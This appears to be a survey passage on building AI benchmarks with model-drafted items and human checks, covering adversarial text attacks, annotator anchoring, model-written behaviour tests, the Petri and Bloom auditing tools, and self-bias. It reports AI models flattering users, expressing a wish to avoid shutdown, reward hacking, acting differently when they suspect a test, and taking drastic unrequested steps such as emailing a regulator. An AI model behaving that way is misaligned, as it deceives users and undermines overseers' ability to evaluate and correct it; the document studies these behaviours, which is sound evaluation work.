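AdaTest produces tests aimed at one model, so they are a poor basis for ranking several. Tests about immigration that had nearly made Microsoft's classifier fail found no failures in Google's at first, but after one more round of drafts Google's failed too. A fixed set of the first tests would have made Google's classifier look better than it was. According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, a later version, AdaTest++, gave more weight to people's skill at organising what they find and testing hypotheses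 about it.

### Automatic attacks and the drafts that people reject

Automatic attacks, by contrast, involve people only at the end. They alter a correctly labelled sentence until a model's answer changes, on the assumption that the label still holds. Some replace words with synonyms, and others introduce typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish".

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark called AdvGLUE by applying 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. They kept an automatically altered text only if it fooled three models, all based on BERT or RoBERTa, and they limited how far it could depart from the original. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in if at least four of them gave it the same label as the original text.

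Only about 10% of the altered texts survived. Wang and colleagues call around 90% of them invalid or ambiguous, which overstates the problem. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80%, partly for failing to fool all three models, and a clear text can still fool only one. People rejected 30% to 40% of the texts they saw for low agreement and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. The total, 50% to 70%, is still far more than the 9% that WANLI's reviewers discarded. The comparison is loose, because WANLI's workers could give a draft any label, while an altered sentence had to keep its old one.

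The surviving texts were hard for models that had not helped to select them. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93% on GLUE to 42% on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa scored 50%, even though models related to it had been used to filter the texts. The penalty for being related to the filters was therefore too small here to put RoBERTa behind ELECTRA.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeat the 90% figure and say they reached the same conclusion for Tibetan. Their system, HITL-GAT, first drops texts in which the number of character edits exceeds a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then compare each altered text with the original and rate it from 1 to 5, and HITL-GAT keeps the text only if all three give it a 4 or 5.

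Requiring annotators to agree unanimously is strict, but the question they answer is less useful than AdvGLUE's. They judge whether two texts look alike or mean much the same, and changing a single syllable could reverse a review's sentiment while leaving it looking nearly identical. Having people label the altered text without seeing the original would check more directly whether the answer key is still correct.

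### Whether editors wave drafts through

An editor who sees a suggested answer first may settle for it, even if they would have chosen differently on their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a theme counted if three of them chose it.

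Without suggestions, the crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, although they also spent some time rating them. The number of quotes under one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

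The most serious result for a test maker is that each model scored much higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Llama 3.1, tested the same way with its own suggestions, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A test maker who has people approve a model's draft answer keys can therefore give that model a large advantage, even though a person decided on every key.

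These labels were subjective, and the unassisted crowd was sometimes wrong. Suggestions can also help people notice something they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of classifying speakers from what they say, human annotators overlooked an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and a model then tagged it correctly.

Reviewers miss errors even when checking facts, which leave less room for opinion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables, but in which the researchers had planted errors. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results can't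 show whether people missed these errors because the suggestions anchored them or because the rules were difficult. Either way, the errors that matter most in an adversarial test are usually conceptual, and at the same rate a reviewer would miss 69% of them.

Beck and colleagues also required some people to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These people rejected fewer suggestions, but their overall accuracy did not suffer because they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. When building a test, though, accepting a bad draft is worse than discarding a sound one, because it puts a wrong answer in the benchmark rather than wasting a few cents. It therefore makes sense to let reviewers discard a draft with one click, as WANLI did.

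A bonus for the most accurate reviewers had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mostly because they overlooked fewer errors. This is only a correlation, so recruiting sceptics might not improve the results.

A simpler protection is to hide the model's answer until the person has given one. WANLI's workers saw GPT-3's sentences but chose the labels themselves. About a third of the filtered drafts were meant to be contradictions, but only 15% of the finished items have that label, so the workers clearly did not just reproduce the intended labels. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own.

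*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, used a similar check. One of its authors audited 420 items with the automated scores hidden and disagreed with the automated labels on 42. Of these, 35 came from a single experiment and turned out to be errors in reading the output, not wrong labels. The other seven were among the remaining 200 items. An outside auditor would have made the result more convincing, but hiding the scores kept them from influencing the first judgement.

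### Whether drafts narrow the range

Even when every draft is correct, a set of model drafts may be less varied than what people would write on their own, though the evidence is mixed. A model can also supply ideas when people run out. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked one bilingual speaker to find English sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. Working alone, this person combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and jobs, and found 4 failures. With AdaTest's drafts, the speaker found 32 failures, which alone covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

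WANLI shows what a writer model may leave out. GPT-3 had trouble writing contradictions, so the dataset has few of them. Of the places WANLI mentions, 46% are in the United States, compared with 26% in MNLI. WANLI has fewer of the known cues that give away the label. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 42%, compared with 50% for an equal amount of MNLI data. But WANLI also has new cues that people would be unlikely to look for, including the words "second" and "was".

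Drafts can also be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). The new items were often valid and cost far less, but they were easier for models than the originals. For DROP, part of the difference may be that the original used a model to reject easy questions. If so, difficulty depends on screening questions against a model as well as on who writes them. AdaTest avoids easy drafts by running each one on the target model before anyone reads it.

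### Drafted test items in 2026

People have less to correct when a better model writes the drafts. For *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data that change over time, automatic checks sent people 41.6% of Qwen3-8B's drafts to correct, but 14.3% of GPT-5.4's. Evaluators who did not know which model had written each item also gave GPT-5.4's accepted drafts the highest ratings, so the difference does not seem to come from the stronger model making errors that the checks miss.

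Automatic checks can still accept many items that experts reject. In *VeriMath* (2026), which drafts mathematics exam questions, the automatic verifier accepted 94% of items. Mathematics educators, who saw neither the verifier's work nor the name of the model, passed about 56% of the 83 items they reviewed. To pass this review, an item had to be correct, match the curriculum, and score at least 4 out of 5 for both clarity and level. Many of the rejected items may therefore have had a correct answer key but failed on another criterion.

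*KLEAR* (2026) used a model to turn 165 Korean questions into new ones that need matching knowledge but apply it differently. Only 15% of the 1,964 drafts passed the automatic checks at the first attempt, and more passed after the model revised them. Annotators then judged each question's wording before seeing the material behind it, and checked the content afterwards. When they rejected a draft, the model received their labels and reasons and tried again.

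Revision rescued 35 of about 49 rejected drafts, and these make up roughly an eighth of the 287 questions in the final test. The revised questions went through the same human check as the others. A new reviewer would be useful for them, since someone who asked for a change may be too ready to accept it.

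## Behaviour tests written by models and checked by people

The annotators who checked KLEAR's questions could compare each answer with its source material. Behaviour tests have no such reference, so someone has to define, for example, how flattery differs from honest encouragement before anyone can mark an answer. Some test makers write multiple-choice questions in which one option represents the bad behaviour. Others let the evaluated model act in an invented situation and have a judge model score what it did. Models now write most of the material for both kinds of test, and people often check only a very small sample.

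### The first model-written behaviour tests

In 2022 Perez, Ringer and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, for which language models wrote 154 sets of questions. Of these, 133 covered personality, political and religious views, and goals. For each trait, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would or would not agree with. A second model estimated how well each statement matched its intended label, and the team kept the clearest ones. The team then asked the evaluated model whether it would make each of these statements.

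In the test for flattery, a model wrote short biographies of imaginary users that hinted at their opinions. Each user then asked a question on which people disagree. The test counts how often the evaluated model gives the answer the user would like to hear, so it needs no correct answer. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Perez and colleagues also found that more training on people's ratings made models express stronger political views and a greater wish to avoid being shut down.

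After the filtering, crowdworkers rated samples of the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than they did for questions written by people.

The 16 sets about risks from advanced AI nevertheless contain many faults. Some questions appear more than ten times, and some records have answer options but no question. A few options include a hint, such as the word "CORRECT". In the sets on seeking power and wealth, the whole answer key was inverted. Crowdworkers who rate questions one at a time cannot notice duplicates, but they should have noticed an inverted key, so that error may have been introduced after the check.

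Perez and colleagues also published questions written by people on the same 16 topics, and the two sets can give very different results. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. An inverted answer key could produce that gap, since a true rate of 12% would appear as 88%. But across all the topics, the difference between the two sets averaged 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5, so two faulty keys cannot be the whole explanation. When a newer model rewrote the questions and kept to the topics that people had chosen, the average gap shrank to 2 or 3 points.

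Even a flawless question of this kind tests only how a model describes itself. A model might answer that it does not want power, yet still take power during a task that allows it.

### Petri: people write the brief and a model plays the scene

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests what a model does in a simulated situation. A person writes a seed instruction, often a single paragraph, that describes the situation and the behaviour to look for. A writer model called the auditor then invents a user, drafts the system prompt (the evaluated model's standing instructions) and carries on a conversation over many turns. If the evaluated model opens a file or sends an email, the auditor makes up the result. A judge model then scores the transcript on scales such as deception and flattery, and passes the most worrying ones to people.

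Petri's first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. Each of two auditors ran every seed on each evaluated model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model.

Most of the human work therefore comes at the start. Anthropic's researchers draft a seed, run it on a few models, read the transcripts and revise the seed where the auditor did something odd. They recommend including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether a seed can bring out the behaviour at all. If the researchers keep the seeds that made an older model misbehave, the selection counts against that model in the results (an own-vote penalty).

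People who check only the most worrying transcripts at the end can throw out false alarms, but they will never see misconduct that the judge scored as harmless. Using three judges from different developers makes it less likely that all of them miss the same thing, but people might still disagree with a verdict all three share.

Anthropic also warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms. A model's average score for deception depends on how many of the 181 seeds give it a chance to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. Petri's scores can support the claim that one model deceives users more often than another on these seeds, but they can't be used to estimate how often either model does so in ordinary use.

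Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI developer.

### Bloom: one behaviour, many scenarios

Petri looks for many kinds of misconduct at once. For measuring one kind in depth, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented a second tool from Anthropic. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour, example transcripts if there are any, and settings such as the length of the conversations. Models then work through four stages:

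1. One model reads the description and writes out what the behaviour is and how it might show itself.
2. It invents scenarios, each with a user, a setting and a system prompt.
3. It plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the evaluated model.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

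The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to make tests for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran the tests on 16 models, with 100 conversations per model in each test, and repeated each test three times. Before the large runs, people checked a few sample scenarios and adjusted the description until the scenarios captured what they meant.

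The choice of writer model can change a test's result. In one experiment, the evaluated model had secret instructions to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When three other writer models ran the conversations, it scored about six points higher than the same model without the instructions. When GPT-5 ran them, the difference was only one point. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean that the writer model was poor at creating situations that bring out the behaviour.

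Model rankings can also shift with how much the model running the test reasons. Gupta and colleagues varied this while comparing how often four Claude models favoured an option tied to themselves. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.38, which chance could easily produce with so few models. The only consistent result was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting. Self-bias could also affect the comparison of all 16 models, because Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, ran and marked the tests and several of the models were related to it.

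### How closely judge models match people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared the scores from 11 judge models with these labels. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92.

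Agreement on an ordinary batch of transcripts would probably be lower. The team chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, and it is easier to agree that a 9 belongs above a 2 than to agree on how to order 2s and 3s. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two Claude models that then came out best. Each of the 12 behaviours has only three or four transcripts, too few to reveal whether the judge misunderstands that behaviour.

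A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. A judge that gave every transcript two points too many would still rank them correctly but would push many of them over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most often on the low and high scores, and the few large disagreements involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

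Their other check comes closer to having an answer key. They instructed a model to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or defending the feelings of objects, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom should then find more of the behaviour than in the same model without the instructions, and it did for nine of ten behaviours, with 50 conversations for each version. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

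This is good evidence that Bloom can detect blatant misconduct. It is weaker evidence for subtle cases, because the instructed model and the test both used the same description of the behaviour. A model that had learned to misbehave in training would not match that description as closely.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) checked how well judges for Petri recognise when an evaluated model suspects it is being tested. They annotated 65 transcripts by hand and compared several judges with their annotations. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the annotations better than Petri's standard judge, which scores all qualities together. They switched to the better judge for suspicion but kept the standard one for the overall score of worrying behaviour, because that score sums up the others. The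 annotations therefore don't validate the overall score, which is Petri's main measure of misconduct. All 65 transcripts had already been flagged for suspicion, so they can reveal false alarms but hardly any misses.

### AdversaBench: fixed references and three judges

Judging a response is easier when someone has written down in advance what a correct one looks like. For *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) wrote 45 short tasks in reasoning, following instructions and using tools, each with a reference answer and a description of the expected behaviour. A writer model alters the task, the evaluated model responds, and three judge models decide whether the response matches the description. If they disagree, a fourth model decides. If the response is acceptable, the writer model tries again, up to five times.

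All 45 tasks ended in a confirmed failure. This is unsurprising because Khandelwal chose a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, to study the judging. The number of attempts is more informative than the failure rate. Tasks about following instructions took 2.4 attempts on average, and the others took 1.1.

Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the responses, but Cohen's κ was slightly below zero. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

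κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each judge voted at random but kept its usual rate of "fail" votes. One judge voted "fail" 97% of the time and another 90%. By chance, both would vote "fail" on 87% of the responses and "pass" on 0.3%, so P_e is about 0.873. They agreed on 86.7% of the responses, so P_o is 0.867 and κ is about −0.05. These percentages fit a pilot with 30 tasks. If the published vote counts cover all 45, agreement was 87% to 91%, and κ is still slightly negative.

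Khandelwal attributes the low κ to the shortage of "pass" votes, which is correct but incomplete. The judges cast seven "pass" votes in total and disagreed on seven responses, so each disagreement was one judge against two, and no two judges passed the same response. The fourth model's verdict matched the majority every time, so a simple majority vote would have given the same results.

The shortage of "pass" votes is also partly due to how Khandelwal counted them. Khandelwal counted one set of votes per task, apparently for the response that ended the search. At the reported averages, the evaluated model must have given around 70 responses, and the judges passed about 25 of them. Leaving out the ones that passed removes most of the cases that could show whether the judges can tell a good response from a bad one.

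According to the paper, Khandelwal was the only person who checked the 45 descriptions, and at least one of them is debatable. Its task is to write a summary in exactly three sentences and also give a detailed explanation. Under the description, three sentences is a strict limit, so a long answer fails. A panel of judges can apply a description consistently, but that doesn't resolve a contradiction in the request. One of the three judges passed the long answer, and a user who wanted the explanation might well have agreed.

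Khandelwal gave 15 of the altered tasks to Llama 3.3 70B to see whether a stronger model would also fail them, and found in a preliminary reading that it failed many. Llama 3.3 70B had also written most of the altered tasks and was one of the three judges, so an unrelated model would have been a better test.

### A question set that no person checked

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery, as a quick measure of whether further training has made a model behave worse. Models both wrote and checked the questions. GPT-4o drafted them in batches of 500, giving each question four options, one of them misaligned. GPT-5.4 rejected questions that were ambiguous, badly formed or unrealistic. Three recent models then answered each remaining question ten times, and the pipeline dropped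 any question on which one of these models chose the misaligned option more than twice.

In one question, a financial adviser asks whether putting all of someone's savings into risky investments is a bold and smart move. Three options urge caution, and only the fourth, which praises the move, counts as flattery.

Like JMedEthicBench's filter, the last filter keeps the questions that the models used for filtering handle well, which tends to raise those models' scores on the final set. Chen and colleagues reason that a question is probably ambiguous if a strong model often picks the bad option. But the model might pick it because it has the fault that the question is meant to detect. If all three models tended to flatter users in a certain situation, the filter would remove the questions that could reveal this.

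The design makes more sense for its actual purpose, which is to compare a model with itself before and after training. A question that the original model nearly always gets right leaves plenty of room for a change to show. Chen and colleagues call the questions a proxy for misconduct in open conversation, and improvements on the proxy may not carry over. Removing suspect training examples reduced misconduct on the questions in most cases. But when they tested the same approach on GPT-4.1 with Petri, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Misconduct rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the full data. The questions may have picked up a change that hardly affects conduct, or Petri may have been too noisy to detect a real one. Having people review a few hundred of the questions would at least show whether the answer key was sound.

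### What dataset builders say they do

Many other tests of unsafe compliance come from red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones.

Only eight of the 22 had people check any of the results, partly because of scale. One interviewee's competition had produced more than two million conversations. The checkers were usually students, colleagues or crowdworkers, and most interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing them. Most interviewees still trusted human judgement more than a model's. One complained that judge models give different scores to the same text on different runs, and another complained that researchers rarely test a judge model before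 relying on it.

People who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. One interviewee noticed that a widely used collection of over 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Another removed 100 copyright items from a different collection because the labels did not match his understanding of the law. Errors like these spread when nobody checks the data, as wrong answers from GSM8K spread into newer tests.

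Interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a failure. If a model goes along with a dangerous request but gives useless instructions, some would count this as a failure, while others would count only responses that pose a real danger. A researcher working abroad could not decide whether questions about cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Such cases need a lawyer, a doctor or someone from the community concerned, but none of the 22 interviewees had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. A second computer scientist who confirms a label may share the first one's assumptions.

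Nineteen of the 22 people in the sample tested only single requests and answers, although several thought that longer conversations reveal more. Petri and Bloom do cover long conversations. The sample came mostly from universities, with 15 doctoral students and only three people from industry, so large AI developers may work quite differently.

### When the evaluated model suspects a test

Longer scenarios give an evaluated model more clues that the situation is artificial, such as a stock company name, inconsistent tool results, or secret documents that turn up too conveniently. A model that identifies the scenario as a likely test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. It could also behave worse if it treats the scenario as fiction in which nobody can be harmed.

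Some models say they suspect they are being tested. In earlier audits that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, certain models voiced this suspicion in 17% to 21% of transcripts. In Bloom's tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 did so repeatedly. These counts are a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

Another measure uses the evaluated model as the judge. The model receives one test transcript and one transcript of real use, and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks the test transcript, and 50% would mean that it cannot tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this rate using two sets of 20 real transcripts, one of ordinary chats and one of coding sessions. They also tried two ways of raising it.

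In the first method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message. A copy of the evaluated model criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the most realistic one. The second method, called Dish, is for coding tasks. It runs the evaluated model inside real coding software, so the system prompt and list of tools are genuine, while the auditor still plays the user.

| Evaluated model | Petri | Petri with revised messages | Petri, coding tasks | Coding tasks with Dish |
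|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

*Realism win rate in per cent, from Ahlqvist and colleagues. The first two columns of figures cover up to 149 seed instructions, and the last two cover 24.*

Both methods help, and combining them on coding tasks helps more than either alone. But with either method, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still pick out the test at least 93% of the time when asked. The gains from revised messages may look larger than they are, because the same model gives the criticism, picks the message and judges the result. Separate judge models did find less voiced suspicion afterwards, which suggests the improvement is partly real, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

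For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used two simpler repairs. It rewrote the seed instructions by hand to add concrete background, and it had a model check each of the auditor's messages and send back implausible ones. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds cut the suspicion score by a median of 21.7%, the checks by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If the two effects were independent, the combined cut would have been about 51%, so the repairs seem to fix mostly different problems.

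Some features that reveal a test are hard to remove because they are what the test is about. A seed about covering up fraud needs a fraud, and few real conversations contain one. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to give the auditor more natural user messages for tests of flattery. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but full transcripts did not, because their harmful premises and the odd course of the conversations still made them identifiable. A low win rate may therefore be partly due to the situation being rare rather than the test being badly made. Comparing tests with real conversations about equally unusual situations would separate these two causes, but such conversations are hard to collect.

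Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it tests. After Anthropic's repairs, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the opportunities for misconduct now came later and amid routine material, and that some models missed them, which likely explains the drop.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. With revised messages, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misconduct in ordinary Petri tests had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge. The more realistic scenarios no longer created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused a blunt request but more often went along with harm hidden inside routine work. Because the scenarios had changed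 too, these results don't show how much suspicion alone had affected the scores.

The clearest evidence on that point comes from a study of reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task by cheating. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real use. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. The artificial look of the earlier tests therefore does not seem to have hidden much cheating. However, a model that still recognises two tests in three could be cheating less than it normally would in both versions.

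## Models that take tests they wrote

Self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test that it writes or marks itself, could have affected Bloom's comparison of 16 models. In 2025 two teams had several models write tests and take one another's, and both found self-bias. Studies from 2026 are more divided, and much of the disagreement seems to depend on where the answer key comes from.

### How a wrong key turns into a point

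Suppose a model writes a 100-question test, and its answer key is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. When it takes the test, it answers the 80 correctly again and repeats 16 of its 20 mistakes. Those mistakes match the key, so it scores 96. A second model answers 85 questions correctly, but 13 of those answers are marked wrong because the key is wrong, so it scores 72. The first model gives at most 84 correct answers, at least one fewer than the second, yet it scores 24 points higher.

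Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, proved that models on average match their own keys at least as often as one another's. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If model i keys the question and later answers it afresh, the two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over the possible answers. If model j supplies the key, the probability is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). For T models, the average with their own keys exceeds the average over all pairings of model and key by

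(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and this one grows as the models' answers diverge.

The proven result holds on average, but not for every model. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. It would match its own answer key only 28% of the time, but it would match an always-correct rival's key 40% of the time. An inconsistent model can therefore do worse on its own test than on a better model's. The own-vote penalty is more predictable, because a model's vote on a filter panel can never raise its own score.

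### Seven writers in mathematics and language

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of mathematics and language understanding. All seven models then took every test. The tests differed in difficulty, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group on the same test. They defined self-bias as

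self-bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test)

The human-written tests were MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If a model matches the reference group on the human-written test, and the group averages 60% on the mathematics test the model wrote, a self-bias of 0.103 means the model scores about 66% on its own test.

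Some models did worse on nearly every model-written test than on the human-written one. Yuan and colleagues traced this to leaks of the human tests into training data. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. A leak raises a model's score on the human test, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is and makes models without the leak look more biased than they are. These errors should largely cancel in the averages, because the same seven models also served as the reference group, but they do not cancel for any single model.

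To find the causes, the researchers let each model supply only one part of a test at a time:

| Part of the self-bias | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | keys for human-written questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of topic | questions, which o3-mini reworded and keyed | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | new wording for human-written questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
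| Whole self-bias | questions, wording and keys | 0.103 | 0.058 |

*From Yuan and colleagues. The percentages are shares of the three parts' sum.*

The parts add up to 0.137 in mathematics and 0.068 in language understanding. Both sums are larger than the whole, so either the parts overlap or the separate experiments overestimate some of them. One likely reason is that the models wrote answer keys for human questions in one experiment and for their own questions in the full test. If a model makes fewer mistakes on questions it wrote, wrong keys matter less in practice than one would expect from the 67%.

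The topic figure has a different weakness. People should have reworded the models' questions and written their answer keys, but that would have taken too much work, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. OpenAI also made two of the seven models that wrote questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If they make the same mistakes as o3-mini, some of what looks like good topic choice is really the same wrong answer appearing in both keys. The order of the three causes is probably right, because wrong keys are the largest cause by a wide margin in both subjects, but the share for each cause is a rough estimate.

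### Three translators that each came first

A text has no single correct translation, so a model that tests translators has to mark their work as well as write the texts. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues studied this at Google and ETH Zurich in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts each in Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo, four languages for which models have little training data. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text marked its translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then turned the marks for each text into ranks.

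| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

*Average rank over the four languages, from Xu and colleagues. Lower is better.*

Each model came first on the translation test it had made. Claude came first by a wide margin on its own test and last on both of the others. Someone choosing a model for translation would have picked a different one depending on which model's test they used.

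Xu and colleagues measured the bias as

bias = (rank the model gives itself) − (average rank the other models give it)

A negative value means that the model favours itself. Claude's bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55, Gemini's is −0.26 and GPT's is −0.29.

The formula is accurate only if the other two models judge fairly, and they do not. For example, suppose two of three equally good translators always rank themselves first and order the other two at random, while the third judges fairly. The third gives itself an average rank of 2, but the others give it an average rank of 2.5, so its bias is measured as −0.5 although it has none. The figures for Gemini, GPT and Claude must therefore include some of their competitors' bias. Even allowing for this, the rankings are unreliable, since three models cannot all be the best.

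To separate writing from marking, the researchers scored translations of the model-written texts with MetricX-QE, a translation-rating program unrelated to the three models. They also had the models mark translations of texts that people had written.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Marks the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
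| Writes and marks | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

*Bias averaged over the four languages, from Xu and colleagues.*

Xu and colleagues concluded that the biases from writing and marking compound. All three models were more biased when they did both than when they only wrote, but only Claude was most biased when it did both. Gemini and GPT were most biased when they only marked. The texts differed between conditions, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that marking caused more bias than writing.

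### Repetitive texts and avoided sentences

A model that writes a text together with its translation may avoid sentences it cannot translate. To test this, Xu and colleagues had the models write some texts alone and others with a translation. MetricX-QE gives lower scores to better translations. Gemini's score on its Bemba texts improved from 8.49 to 2.73 when it also had to write a translation. The scores for GPT and Claude improved much less, from 5.33 to 4.76 and from 4.07 to 3.89. All three models' scores also improved in Aymara.

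Avoiding hard sentences may not fully explain Gemini's large change. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of the texts that Gemini wrote alone contained long runs of repeated words, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Writing a translation alongside may have kept Gemini from repeating words this way, which would improve the scores even if its sentences were no easier.

The models also favoured themselves when they wrote no translations, so avoidance cannot be the only cause. Xu and colleagues think that a model weak in a language reuses a few phrases of its own, which it then translates better than other models do. For each text, they measured how many short character strings it shared with the five most similar texts from the same model, and with the five most similar from each other model. In Aymara and Bemba, every model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other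 models' texts, even across different topics. This pattern disappeared in English, where all three models write varied prose. When the models wrote in English for translation into Aymara or Bemba, their bias stayed between -0.15 and 0.15.

There is little direct evidence that a model handles its own quirks better than other models do. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, then translated the repetition as "carrying out various other activities". Going by the published percentages, Gemini cleaned up only 12 of its 89 repetitive texts in this way. GPT cleaned up 8 of the same texts and Claude 5, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

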